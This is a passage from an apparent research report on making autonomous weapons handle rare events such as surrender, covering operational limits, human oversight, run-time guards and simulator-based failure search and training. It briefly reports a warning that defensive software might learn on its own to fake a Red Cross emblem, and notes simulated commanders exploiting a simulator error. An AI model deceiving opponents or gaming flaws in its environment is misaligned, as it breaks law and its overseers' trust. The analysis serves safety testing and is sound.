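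This point concerns advice to commanders and doesn't justify training a drone to gamble. It does show that protecting against rare disasters has a drawback. Scoring a policy on its worst episodes would help surrendering soldiers, but it would also make the policy less likely to take risks that might win a battle.

### Keeping the machine away from the event

The simplest alternative to making a machine able to handle a rare event is to limit where it operates and what it may attack. Sparrow considers this the most promising of the policies he examines. Aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender in flight, so a weapon confined to air combat would not need to recognise surrender. Tanks, ships and submarines surrender with conspicuous signals that a machine could plausibly learn to recognise. Surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry in towns or jungle.

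John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, favoured tighter limits on targets and munitions. An army might let autonomous weapons attack only unmanned systems, forces that are firing at the time, or enemy weapons but not the people using them. Sparrow replies that soldiers would stop firing whenever such a machine came near, as they are entitled to do. He adds that a shot powerful enough to disable a gun usually puts its crew at some risk.

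An army can also limit how long the machine acts alone. Sparrow describes a weapon as on a "tight leash" if it strikes soon after launch at targets its operator can see, and he leaves the check for surrender to the operator. A heavy torpedo may run for 40 minutes. If the target ship surrendered in that time and was still destroyed, he would call it a tragedy but not a war crime. The Ukrainian drone that flies its last 500 metres alone fits the "tight leash" description well.

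A weapon on a "long leash" may search for a long time for targets that nobody has picked out. Sparrow is undecided about whether using such a weapon is ethical if it cannot recognise surrender. One of his concerns is the number of possible targets. If each enemy unit independently has a 1% chance of having surrendered, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of two possible targets has surrendered. With 50 possible targets, the chance is about 40%.

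Restrictions help less with the other rare events. Friendly aircraft and false warnings occur in the airspace that air defences have to protect, and an enemy can design deceptions for any area the machine may enter. Conditions within the area can also change. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training. For instance, a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston may do badly in Germany. They also expect operators to use loosely defined tools for untested tasks. They were writing about software that advises commanders, but an army short of weapons would be similarly tempted to use a drone outside the open country it was cleared for.

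### Handing the decision to a person

People can handle surrender through a machine if they have a clear picture and a working link. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes footage of operators keeping surrendering soldiers in view while guiding them to Ukrainian positions. It also reports a claim by the manufacturer DevDroid that three Russians surrendered to its remotely controlled ground robot. These accounts come from one side and describe its successes, so they would not include surrenders that operators missed.

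People can also draw on evidence that the machine lacks, as officers did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, when they had only minutes to do so.

Sparrow finds two faults with requiring a person's permission to attack. If the machine asks only in doubtful cases, it won't ask when it wrongly classifies a surrendering man as still fighting. So even if a person decides how to respond to a rare event, the machine must still recognize it. Asking before every attack would avoid this problem, but then a jammed link would prevent the machine from attacking, and a fast battle would leave the operator too little time to decide well. For surrender, the link is probably the bigger problem, because an attentive operator with live video could often call off the attack during the drone's 18-second final approach.

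Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose to deal with machine speed by pairing human operators with machine "proxy" operators. The human operators would watch for patterns in battlefield behaviour to assess the weapons' performance. This might reveal a weapon that keeps making the same mistake, but not a mistake in handling a single surrender, because one event doesn't form a pattern.

Even with enough time, a person may trust the machine too much. Simpson and colleagues warn that seeing a prediction with 99% confidence may lead a commander to take greater risks.

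### Adding a run-time guard

A run-time guard is a separate, simpler mechanism that overrides a learned policy at set limits. It works well for events that affect something easy to measure. A 1907 Hague convention, which Sparrow cites, offers an early example. It bans free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of release. A mine that disarms on a timer doesn't have to recognise a fishing boat that drifts into it the next day, because it is already harmless.

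Similarly, a drone could disarm itself whenever it left its permitted area or lost track of its position. This would reduce the danger from a long-range drone with a system error, whatever its cause. Guards can therefore help even with events that nobody has foreseen, if they push a measured quantity past its limit.

Surrender has no such measure. Nardacci suggests that a machine should pause for verification, or refuse to engage, while it cannot tell whether someone is surrendering. But the machine first has to detect a possible surrender, normally with a classifier that has the same shortage of examples as any other. Engineers could make the classifier oversensitive, so that it missed fewer surrenders but spared more fighters who were not surrendering. Nardacci wants them to justify the opposite choice in writing.

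An electronic beacon would avoid the problem, because a receiver can check for a signal without interpreting a gesture. Human Flag takes this approach, requiring lethal systems to pause after detecting and verifying its signal. Sparrow had already judged beacons plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles in 2015, but thought it wildly implausible that militias would equip all their members with them. Beacons would also remove the need to recognise other forms of surrender only if armies agreed that no other form counted, which would be disastrous for a soldier who had lost his beacon.

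A guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. A patrol drone can fly away, but an air-defence battery that holds fire because a track might be a friendly aircraft may let a missile through.

### Not deploying the machine

An army can also decide not to use the machine. This prevents any harm the machine would have caused, even in events nobody has foreseen, but soldiers or remotely piloted drones then have to deal with rare events instead. Sparrow notes that soldiers often fail to recognise surrender, so if a machine did better, more people would be killed while trying to surrender if it were kept out of use. An army without the machine may also have no defence against missiles too fast for a human crew. Its enemy may use such machines anyway, and the Russian V2U already seems able to select its own targets.

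Given the alternatives, the original argument shows only that some machines need their own ability to handle some rare events. A machine that hunts people, or vehicles with people inside, long after launch and without a dependable link needs to be able to recognise surrender. An air-defence system that has to fire within seconds needs its own way to tell friendly aircraft from missiles. A drone that attacks a target its operator was watching moments earlier has much less need of such abilities. No designer can specify how a machine should handle events that nobody has foreseen, so protection against those has to come mostly from restrictions and guards.

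### What if the enemy feigns surrender?

If a machine spares anyone with raised hands, enemy soldiers have a reason to fake surrender. Sparrow describes soldiers who signal surrender whenever the machine is about to attack, wait for it to leave and then start fighting again. This is easy to do because the machine cannot take prisoners. He adds that if no manned unit is near enough to take them prisoner, even soldiers who surrendered sincerely may take up arms again after a reasonable time. Both sides might then come to suspect every surrender to a machine, which would be disastrous for soldiers who surrender sincerely.

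Feigned surrender is a standard example of perfidy, and Sparrow considers it illegal to fool a drone into leaving this way. The 1977 protocol's ban plainly covers a man who feigns surrender and then shoots the soldier who comes to collect him. It less clearly covers a man who has only fooled a drone into leaving, since he has not yet killed, injured or captured anyone.

Armies seem to exploit protected status, although the evidence is partisan. Forces News' *Perfidy in Pokrovsk* reports Ukrainian accounts of Russian soldiers infiltrating the city in civilian clothes. *The Kremlin does not teach its troops how to behave while surrendering*, from Ukraine's national news agency, Ukrinform, alleges that Russia encourages its troops to feign surrender and kill their captors. These tricks are aimed at people, but *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini,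 2022) discusses deliberate attacks on the recognition software of autonomous weapons.

Machines might learn perfidy on their own. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) summarises a warning by the researchers Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese that software defending a military network might fake a Red Cross emblem to make attackers stop.

Nardacci replies that the law has always applied in wars where fighters deceive each other, and that false signals do not suspend the duty to spare people who surrender. He wants developers to test their systems against spoofed signals before deployment. His reply answers the legal objection but not the military one, because each fighter who deceives the machine may kill someone later.

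The immediate risk is smaller for a machine, however, because a soldier who accepts a false surrender may die, while an army whose drone accepts one loses an attack or, at worst, the drone. With the earlier weighting of 100 to 1 against shooting a surrendering man, holding fire is the better choice until more than 99% of the signals are false. If fighters who fake surrender later do so much damage that sparing one is ten times as bad, the limit falls to about 91%. These weights are invented, but with either one, an enemy would have to fake nearly all its surrenders before shooting became the better choice.

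A drone can also stay and watch. It could lawfully attack a man who fired again after surrendering, and its recording could support a prosecution. Sparrow accepts that a machine might recognise such an open betrayal, but he doubts that it could judge the same unit's intentions if the unit raised its hands a second time.

Taking surrendering soldiers prisoner removes most of the incentive to fake surrender. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project, which the Lieber Institute's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* examines, invites Russian soldiers to surrender to drones. When operators guide those soldiers to Ukrainian lines, anyone faking surrender is captured too.

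## How are rare scenarios found or built in a simulator?

An autonomous system that has to recognise surrender, or tell a friendly aircraft from a missile, needs training examples, and combat footage supplies few. Engineers can produce more in a simulator by searching it for conditions in which the system fails, or by building new scenarios from records, experts' ideas or generative software. A search finds only what the simulator can already produce. For example, a search of the US Army's OpSim would never find a surrender, because its units cannot surrender.

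### Searching for failures

A failure search automatically looks for plausible conditions in which a system fails. Engineers first define failure as something the simulator can measure, such as two aircraft passing within a set distance, or a drone firing at a man with his hands up. They then let an algorithm control the surroundings while the machine under test behaves as usual. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving study in which the algorithm moved a pedestrian, chose the errors in the car's sensors, and earned a reward when the car hit the pedestrian.

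With that reward alone, the algorithm could learn to make the pedestrian leap under the wheels or to blind every sensor at once. Adaptive stress testing, a well-known form of failure search, therefore also rewards the algorithm for choosing likely disturbances, for example by adding up the logarithms of their probabilities. Suppose one crash needs three independent disturbances that each occur one time in ten, and another needs a single one-in-a-million gust. In base-10 logarithms, the first crash scores −3 and the second −6, so the algorithm learns to produce the first. The simulator stores the conditions of each failure, so engineers can replay the episode to look for the cause and later use the episode in training.

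Adaptive stress testing began as a way to test ACAS X, an American system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Near-collisions are so rare that random simulated encounters hardly ever contain one. The method therefore searched for the most likely near-collisions by steering the random parts of each encounter, such as the pilots' manoeuvres.

Corso and colleagues point out that searches of this kind can settle on a single type of failure, whether the most likely, the worst or the first one found. Adaptive stress testing of a controller that had to keep a simulated pendulum upright concentrated on one way of falling. A team testing a drone could collect a thousand episodes in which low sun hides a man's hands, and never learn that the drone also fails in fog. These searches also rely on guesses about which disturbances are likely, so *Autonomous Vehicle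 Risk Assessment* proposes learning the pattern of sensor errors from data before the search starts.

### How often would such a failure occur in the field?

A search makes failures common, so counting them doesn't show how common they would be in the field. Importance sampling corrects for this. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of episode *x* in the field and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered simulator, the importance weight of the episode is

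*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)

To estimate the failure rate, engineers add up the weights of the failed episodes and divide by the total number of episodes.

Suppose that one patrol in 10,000 contains a surrender and that engineers raise this to one in ten in the simulator. Each patrol with a surrender then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. If 1,000 simulated patrols include 100 surrenders and the drone fires in 20 of them, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or one wrongful attack in 50,000 patrols.

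Plain sampling, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, would need about five million patrols to estimate that rate with a relative error of 10%, while the altered simulator needs about 4,900. The gain grows as the failure gets rarer. For a failure that occurs once in a billion episodes, Corso and colleagues estimate that plain sampling would need 100 billion episodes.

The method works only if the altered simulator gives some probability to every failure that could occur in the field, because a failure that never appears can't be counted. The engineers must also know *p*(*x*), the probability of each scenario in the field. If they assume that surrenders occur in one patrol in 10,000 but the real rate is one in 20,000, the true rate of wrongful attacks is half the estimate, and nothing in the simulation would show the mistake.

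Choosing a good *q* by hand is difficult, and a bad choice can make the estimate worse than plain sampling. The cross-entropy method finds one in rounds. To test an air-defence battery, engineers might:

1. simulate 1,000 flights by friendly aircraft, with speeds, angles and radar noise drawn from the current *q*;
2. sort the flights by how confidently the battery's software takes the aircraft for a missile;
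3. keep the worst 100, even if the battery didn't fire in any of them;
4. shift *q* towards the conditions in those 100, counting each flight by its importance weight, and start again.

In the first rounds, the worst flights are only mildly confusing. As *q* shifts, they become more confusing, until many of them end with the battery firing. The method can therefore start from a random sample that contains no failures.

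### The highway test of 2018

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tried the cross-entropy method on a self-driving car. They simulated a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars, driven by networks trained to imitate drivers in recorded traffic. They measured danger by the time to collision, which is how soon two cars would hit each other if they kept going as they were. The algorithm could change the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, and adjust the other drivers' behaviour within narrow limits that kept it human-like.

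The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous episodes as plain sampling. It learned to box the car in and to make the cars behind it about 20% faster. It also favoured sideswipes, because O'Kelly and colleagues defined failure by the time to collision, measured from the centre of the car. A car is narrower than it is long, so a vehicle touching its side is closer to the centre than one touching its bumper.

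The estimates improved less than one might expect from the number of dangerous episodes. For the rarest events, 100,000 plain runs gave a rate of 20 per million with a standard error of 14. With the tuned simulator, 100,000 runs also gave 20, with a standard error of 9, and a plain sample of 1.3 million runs gave 12, with a standard error of 3. The 100,000 tuned runs don't include the half a million runs used for tuning (100 rounds of 5,000). Those extra runs are less of a drawback for engineers who want the failures and don't need a rate, since they can also use the failures found during tuning.

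For somewhat more common events, the tuned simulator gave a rate of 1,080 per million, compared with 1,330 in the large plain sample. The gap is about two and a half standard errors and may be due to chance, but importance sampling tends to give low estimates when the sample misses a few episodes with large weights.

In the 2018 study, the algorithm set the conditions at the start of each run. Corso and colleagues let it choose a new disturbance at every step, which suits events that unfold over time, such as a surrender. They also trained several versions of *q* together to cover different types of failure. But they tested this only on the pendulum, and a battlefield has far more types of failure.

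### Searches in military simulators

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the US military, built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) for test ranges. Live trials of unmanned vehicles are slow and expensive, so the tool searches in simulation for the few that would be most informative. It looks for "performance boundaries", where a tiny change in conditions changes the outcome.

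*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a scenario-search tool tested on a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle had to reach a goal and return before its battery ran out, with three 400-metre obstacles in the way. After each batch of runs, the tool fits a statistical model that predicts the score for every untried obstacle layout and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs the layouts where the predicted score changes steeply or the uncertainty is high. At the end, it pairs neighbouring layouts that had different outcomes. These pairs help engineers find what caused the difference, because the two runs are otherwise very similar.

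The early version of the search assumed that the same layout always gives the same result. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, added shifting currents and navigation errors and ran 40,000 layouts ten times each. In one layout, the vehicle succeeded fully on the first run, returned safely without finishing its mission on the second, and finished the mission but broke a safety rule on the third. In separate tests on artificial functions, the search still found the boundaries under moderate noise, but under strong noise it did no better than spreading its samples evenly. Combat is also noisy, so a search for sharp boundaries may find little unless engineers hold most of the conditions fixed.

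*AI-driven adaptive analysis for finding emergent behavior in military capability design* (2024) introduces LANTERN, a procedure for searching computationally demanding military simulations for extreme outcomes. It is meant to help the US Air Force decide what equipment and tactics to invest in, though the same search could supply training scenarios. The paper distinguishes two kinds of rare outcome. Some occur only at unusual settings, such as one particular flight path, and averaging over many runs reveals them. Others can occur at ordinary settings, but only through an unlucky chain of events, so averaging hides them.

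For the first kind, simulated aircraft flew past air defences to a target, and the search varied where they turned. Three narrow ranges of turning points gave good odds of survival. A standard search found one of them and stayed there. A new method, PIONEER, divides up the possible turning points and moves on after each find. In eight repeated searches, it found 88% of the good ranges with 3% of the computation used to map them by dense random sampling. The 3% figure overstates the saving, because finding three ranges doesn't require such dense sampling. PIONEER was about four times as successful as ordinary random sampling at finding all three.

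For the second kind, four fighters fought four others, and the search targeted missiles that missed by unusually large distances. It found 140% more of these misses than random sampling did with the same amount of simulation. But in the search that the article illustrates, both methods failed to find a second cluster of extreme misses.

Each test varied only one condition, but a surrender involves at least six. The article also assumes that the extreme outcomes are real features of the battle and that someone else removes any caused by simulator errors. That is a large assumption, since the US Army's artificial commanders exploited such an error.

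The Pentagon plans to invest more in simulation. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy with seven priority projects, including one for simulation called "Ender's Foundry". The press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, describes the project in one sentence, as faster simulation with AI and "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". This presumably means that developers and units in the field will exchange results with the simulators. The release does not mention rare events.

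### Rebuilding incidents and writing new ones

When a simulator lacks an event, engineers have to build it, and real incidents are the obvious starting point. Ding (2023), in *Critical Scenario Generation for Developing Trustworthy Autonomy*, calls this method "log replay" and cites work at Waymo, the self-driving car company, that replayed fatal crashes in simulation. Replayed scenarios are realistic, but most recordings show ordinary traffic, so engineers must select the ones worth replaying.

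To simulate the false alarm of 1983, developers could keep the conditions that investigators established, including the sunlight, the high clouds and the satellites' angle of view, and vary accidental details, such as the number of false launches and the delay before ground radar reported. A system that had learned to distrust only reports of exactly five missiles would fail when that number changed.

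People in a recording can't react to what the simulated drone does. If the simulated drone backs away from a surrendering man where the real drone flew closer, the man still behaves as he did in the recording. Engineers therefore have to replace him with a simulated actor who responds to the drone, which means relying on their own ideas of how people surrender.

Experts can also write scenarios for events that have never happened. A red team, a group assigned to think like the enemy, might ask how to get a drone to attack an ambulance on the drone's own side. The "chaos team" proposed for command software would do similar work. Ding objects that expert design takes a lot of time and cannot go beyond what the experts know. The time matters less for the few events grave enough to deserve it. The limits of the experts' knowledge are harder to overcome, but an army can reduce them by including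 people with different experience, such as former prisoners of war, drone pilots and engineers.

### Learned opponents and generated scenes

Engineers can also train a simulated enemy by rewarding it whenever the machine fails. This is a failure search in which the algorithm controls people instead of weather. Ding used this method to place cyclists in front of a self-driving car. It caused collisions efficiently, but the collisions lacked variety and realism. A later version learned several types of collision and used a model of real traffic as a constraint.

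People can also play the enemy against an AI. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that US Marines and other service members will fight an AI-controlled adversary in simulated wargames with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The tournament was announced as a contest rather than a search for training scenarios. But players have good reason to try tactics that the AI handles badly, and a record of the ones that worked would be useful for training.

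Generative software learns from existing scenes and produces new ones. Ding used a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses a scene into a short list of numbers and another rebuilds the scene from them. Engineers can create new scenes by choosing new numbers. If they choose numbers partway between those for an ordinary scene and those for a collision, they get a scene of intermediate danger, so they can adjust how difficult the scene is.

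*Generating Useful Accident Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, 2022) represents a real traffic scene as a compressed set of numbers and changes them until another vehicle hits the car under test. A model of real traffic turns the numbers back into movements, so the vehicles still move plausibly. A second search then looks for a way the car could have avoided the collision, because an unavoidable crash isn't useful for training. Military scenarios need the same check. If a friendly aircraft with a dead identification signal looks exactly like a missile on every available sensor, training won't help the battery tell them apart, and the army needs another sensor or a different rule for opening fire.

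World models are learned simulators that predict what a machine's sensors will show after each action it takes. To simulate a surrender, such a model would need footage of what people do after a drone holds off attacking, and armies have little of it.

### A surrender scenario from start to finish

In an invented example, the patrol drone from earlier flies over a trench beside a tree line, where four enemy infantrymen are firing at troops 300 metres away. All four are lawful targets at the start.

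The builders first have to write surrender into the simulator. At a random moment, one soldier's hidden state changes from fighting to giving up. Over about eight seconds, he stops firing, puts down his rifle, climbs out of the trench and raises his hands. Performers in motion-capture suits can supply the movements, some in heavy kit and some pretending to be exhausted. If every surrender used the same animation, the classifier could learn to recognise only that animation. The builders therefore need many performers, and the same people should also act the cases that only resemble surrender.

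Simulated scenes are easier to label than combat footage because the builders set the man's intention themselves. But intention alone isn't enough, because Article 41 protects a man whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as surrendering, and a man may decide to give up behind a wall where no camera can see him. The simulator should therefore record at every moment whether the man is surrendering and whether the drone has a clear view of his signal. Military lawyers would have to decide how clear that view must be.

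The builders also have to decide what the drone should do. In this example, it breaks off its attack, keeps the man in view from a distance and alerts its operator. If the link is down, it watches until its battery reaches a set reserve, then leaves. The episode must run long enough for the situation to change again, because the man may wait, walk towards the drone's side of the front or pick up his rifle, and his own army may fire at him.

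The builders then choose which conditions to vary. They get 7,680 combinations from five levels of light, four kinds of weather, a daylight or thermal camera, four distances, six gestures, one to four men surrendering, and a link that works or doesn't. Fifty random variations of each make 384,000 episodes. These would take about 80 hours at the speed of the US Army's OpSim study, but OpSim didn't render camera images. In the highway test, runs with images took about 15 times as long as runs without, and at that ratio the 80 hours would become 50 days. A failure search can instead start with a few thousand random episodes and then concentrate on the combinations that the drone handles badly. The builders should also record how often they think each condition occurs in the field, because the importance weights depend on these estimates. For gestures, the estimates will be mostly guesswork.

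The scenario also needs near misses, such as a man who looks like he is surrendering but isn't, or one who is protected but doesn't look it. If every simulated man with raised arms were surrendering, the drone could learn that raised arms always mean surrender.

| What the camera shows | What is happening | May the drone attack him? |
|---|---|---|
| Both hands up, rifle on the ground | The man is surrendering | No |
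| One arm up, the other out of sight | He is throwing a grenade | Yes |
| Both arms pushing upwards | He is lifting a camouflage net off a gun | Yes |
| A hand above his eyes, rifle in the other | He is looking for the drone against the sun | Yes |
| A man lying still, no signal | He is unconscious from a wound | No |
| Hands up, then a sprint for the trees | He surrendered and is now trying to escape | Yes, once he tries to escape |
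| Hands up while a second man fires | One man is surrendering and the other is not | Not the first man; the second, if the shot can spare the first |
| Hands up, rifle still slung on his back | He is surrendering but was afraid to touch the rifle | No, if his intention is clear |

The most useful near misses come in pairs that differ in one detail, like the neighbouring layouts that RAPT returns. Engineers could raise the man's hands a little at a time, from his chest to above his head, note where the drone stops attacking, and show the same clips to experienced soldiers. Suppose most of the soldiers recognised a surrender once the hands reached shoulder height, but the drone kept attacking until they were above the head. The drone would then shoot men whom most of the soldiers would have spared. The engineers should add the clips between those two heights to the training set, and keep other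 clips, with different performers and places, out of it for testing.

The soldiers' answers also show whether the scenario is solvable. If none of them can tell from the drone's own video whether a man is surrendering, the clip can't teach the drone to recognize surrender, but it may still help train the drone to wait or move to a better viewpoint when it can't tell.

### Plausible or new?

A search that favours likely disturbances tends to find failures that involve familiar conditions. This suits events caused by nature or worn equipment, because people can measure how often particular sun and weather conditions or sensor faults occur, and nobody arranges them to defeat the machine.

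Importance sampling is poorly suited to enemy deception, because the enemy chooses what to do after studying the machine. Suppose engineers estimate *p*(*x*) from past footage, and the enemy invents a decoy that appears in none of it. The estimated probability of the decoy is zero, so its importance weight is also zero. The machine could fail against the decoy in every simulated episode without changing the estimated failure rate. Rempe's method has a similar limit. It keeps scenes plausible by keeping them close to recorded traffic, so it will tend to treat a manoeuvre that no recorded driver made as implausible, however dangerous the manoeuvre is.

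O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their search can find dangerous scenarios efficiently even if the model of normal traffic is wrong, although the estimated probabilities are then much less meaningful. An army could therefore use the search and ignore the probabilities, but it would still need some requirement of plausibility. Without one, the search will produce scenarios in which soldiers sprint at 60 kilometres an hour or a decoy gives off no heat in any direction, and training on them wastes time.

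For deception, a better requirement is that the enemy could carry out the trick and would gain from it. A red team can judge whether the enemy could afford it, whether troops could carry it out under fire and whether it would work often enough to justify the effort. These judgements are subjective, and the red team may dismiss the trick that the enemy later uses, but they allow the simulator to include scenarios that have never happened.

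It makes sense to store the two sorts of scenario separately. One collection holds failures from weather, faults and ordinary accidents, each with a probability. The other holds feasible tricks without probabilities, because any number would be invented. If the two were mixed, either the tricks would get weights near zero and be overlooked, or the estimated failure rate would be meaningless.

### How generated data loses unusual cases

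Generative software can leave out the rare events that engineers want more of. A generator learns to reproduce the patterns in its training data, and the rarest patterns have the fewest examples. If engineers train a second generator on the first one's output, it loses even more of the rare events.

If one clip in a collection of 10,000 shows a surrender, and a generator reproduces frequencies perfectly, a new set of 10,000 clips has a 37% chance of containing no surrender, the same as the training run of 10,000 episodes described earlier. Once surrender has disappeared, no later generator trained on the output can bring it back. If each new generator learns only from 10,000 clips made by the previous one, the chance that surrender has disappeared is 53% after two rounds and 73% after five. Real generators do worse on rare events because they also make errors, and because people who clean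 the output discard clips that look odd.

When language models are trained repeatedly on text from earlier models, uncommon content disappears first and the output later becomes repetitive. Machine-learning researchers call the general effect model collapse. It is much milder when a drone is trained once on generated scenes than when each new generator is trained on the last one's output, so it doesn't make such scenes useless.

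Keeping the real clips in every training set keeps surrenders from disappearing entirely. If the generator accepts instructions, a property Ding calls controllability, engineers can also ask for surrenders and count how many they get. But the count can mislead, because a generator that has seen one real surrender can turn it into 10,000 clips with different weather, uniforms and camera angles, and the man may still surrender the same way in all of them.

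## How is training changed so that the rare scenarios shape behaviour?

Simulated surrenders may fail to change a drone's behaviour for two reasons. They may come up too rarely in training for the policy to learn a response, or the training objective may give them so little weight that the response loses more reward than it gains. Showing surrenders more often solves the first problem, but the second requires changing the objective.

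### Showing the event more often

In the earlier patrol example, a fast policy earns 1 point per patrol but loses 100 in the one patrol in 10,000 that contains a surrender, while a careful policy earns 0.98 every time. Suppose the simulator now puts a surrender into one patrol in ten. Each patrol with a surrender then has the importance weight of 0.001 worked out earlier, and every other patrol gets 0.9999 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. The fast policy's weighted average is

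0.1 × 0.001 × (−99) + 0.9 × 1.111 × 1 = 0.99.

The careful policy's score is 0.98. Both scores are the same as at field frequencies, so training still favours the fast policy. Full reweighting gives training a thousand times as many surrenders but restores the original objective exactly.

Making surrenders more common in training gives a more accurate estimate of each policy's average. When surrenders are as rare as they are in the field, the fast policy's average over 1,000 patrols is typically off by about 0.03, three times the gap between the two policies. When one patrol in ten includes a surrender, the typical error falls to about 0.01. The change also gives the policy enough surrenders to find a good response by trial and error, which may be all it needs if that response doesn't worsen results on other patrols. For example, training could now find a policy of flying fast and breaking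 off whenever the drone sees raised hands, which would average about 1.

Engineers can also leave the weights out. The fast policy then averages −9 and the careful one 0.98, so training produces the careful policy, but only because the drone is trained as if one patrol in ten encounters a surrender.

Limiting the weights keeps the calculation stable, but it can change which policy the army gets. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, keep every weight between 1/5 and 5 for stability. In the patrol example, the same limit would raise the weight of a surrender from 0.001 to 0.2, and training would select the careful policy instead.

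### From network failures to road junctions

The method goes back to Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. They assumed a simulator in which engineers know the event's true probability and can change it, but can change nothing else. Their algorithm also works out how often to show the event:

1. Start with an even chance of the event at every step.
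2. Let the policy act, and let the simulator trigger the event with the current probability.
3. Multiply the result (the reward plus the estimated value of what follows) by the importance weight, and use it to correct the estimate of the policy's value.
4. Keep running estimates of how much of that value comes from events and how much from ordinary steps.
5. Set the event's probability to its share of the two, and return to step 2.

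Under this rule, the fast patrol policy would encounter a surrender in about one patrol in 100. Measuring the policy's average to a given accuracy would then take about a twenty-fifth as many patrols as it would if surrenders were as frequent as they are in the field. A policy that still has to discover how to respond to a surrender may need to encounter them more often.

Frank and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days, and undelivered traffic brought heavy penalties. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days and quickly settled on an estimate of the network's value. Ordinary learning gave erratic estimates for much longer but reached the same value in extended runs, as expected when the weights do not change the objective.

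Their algorithm measures a fixed policy but doesn't improve it. It also assumes that the policy doesn't affect whether events happen. This suits a broken cable better than a surrender, since soldiers may surrender because a drone is hovering over them. Later methods do improve the policy. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) developed one that learns which rare events to oversample while keeping its estimates of how to adjust the policy unbiased. *FIRE* (2022), which deals with moving computing tasks between servers that sometimes fail, uses the weights in Q-learning, a method that chooses actions by learning the value of each.

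*Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments* (Arief, Timmerman and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a simulated self-driving car. The researchers first trained other drivers with adjustable levels of aggressiveness. The car then practised among these drivers, with each reward multiplied by an importance weight based on recorded traffic. After each round, a cross-entropy search found the levels at which the car did worst, and the next round included more drivers at those levels. The researchers dropped situations that the car still couldn't learn to handle after a few rounds.

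The researchers compared three rounds of this training method with simpler training, and weighted the test results to match real traffic at German junctions and roundabouts. A timeout means the car neither crashed nor got through in time.

| How training chose the other drivers | Junctions: success / collision / timeout | Roundabouts: success / collision / timeout |
|---|---|---|
| All levels equally, no weights | 75% / 23% / 1% | 79% / 15% / 5% |
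| All levels equally, with weights | 85% / 13% / 2% | 75% / 18% / 7% |
| As in recorded traffic | 82% / 8% / 10% | 80% / 3% / 16% |
| New method, three rounds | 93% / 3% / 3% | 82% / 8% / 8% |

The new method was clearly better at junctions. At roundabouts, the car trained on recorded traffic had fewer collisions, and the new method had a higher success rate only because its car got stuck less often. Adding weights to the even mix of drivers nearly halved collisions at junctions but slightly increased them at roundabouts. Arief and colleagues also project success rates of 98% and 94% after ten rounds. Failures were common enough to occur in every hundred runs, so the experiment provides little evidence about an event that occurs once in 10,000.

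### Raising the penalty or setting a limit

Engineers can increase the penalty if the objective undervalues the event, but the right size depends on a probability that nobody knows well, as the patrol example showed. They therefore usually have to try a value, retrain and check the result. Tangri and Calliess (2026) warn in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that this tuning may require too many resources, and that a value fixed in advance may produce an unsafe policy or one that fails to learn.

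The alternative is a hard constraint. Engineers record harm separately from the reward and require the policy to keep harm within a limit before it gets any reward for speed. The limit might allow an attack on a surrendering man in at most one patrol in a million. The fast policy exceeds that limit a hundredfold, and no number of quick patrols can make up for that. But the constraint still depends on the estimated frequency of surrender. If the limit were one patrol in 15,000 and engineers estimated that surrenders happen on one in 20,000, the fast policy would pass while attacking every man who surrendered.

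One way to train under a constraint is to adjust the penalty automatically, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy is below the limit. Constrained policy optimisation, another common method, changes the policy in small steps. Each step moves to the nearby policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the method takes a step that lowers the cost.

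All such methods need a reliable estimate of how often the policy breaks the limit, and counting violations gives a poor one when they are rare. Tangri and Calliess instead use the mean *μ* and the variance *σ*² of the cost over all episodes. Cantelli's inequality states that, whatever the shape of the distribution, the probability of a cost at least *λ* above the mean is no more than

*σ*² ÷ (*σ*² + *λ*²).

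With a mean cost of 10, a standard deviation of 5 and a limit of 45, that is 25 ÷ (25 + 1,225), or 2%.

One study compared five training methods on three simulated tasks, allowing the policy to exceed the cost limit in at most 2% of episodes. In a task where a robot steers around hazards, unconstrained training broke the limit in 51% of episodes and earned 69 points. The study's own method broke it in 1.1% and earned 4, while a method based on the worst episodes broke it in 1.5% and earned 6.4. With a four-legged robot on a limited battery, the study's method was the only one to stay under 2% on average, at 0.2%, but it earned 81 points compared with 1,321 for unconstrained training. Some of the reward had to be given up to stay within the limit. The rest was lost because the inequality used by the method has to hold for every possible distribution, so it rejects some policies that are safe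 enough.

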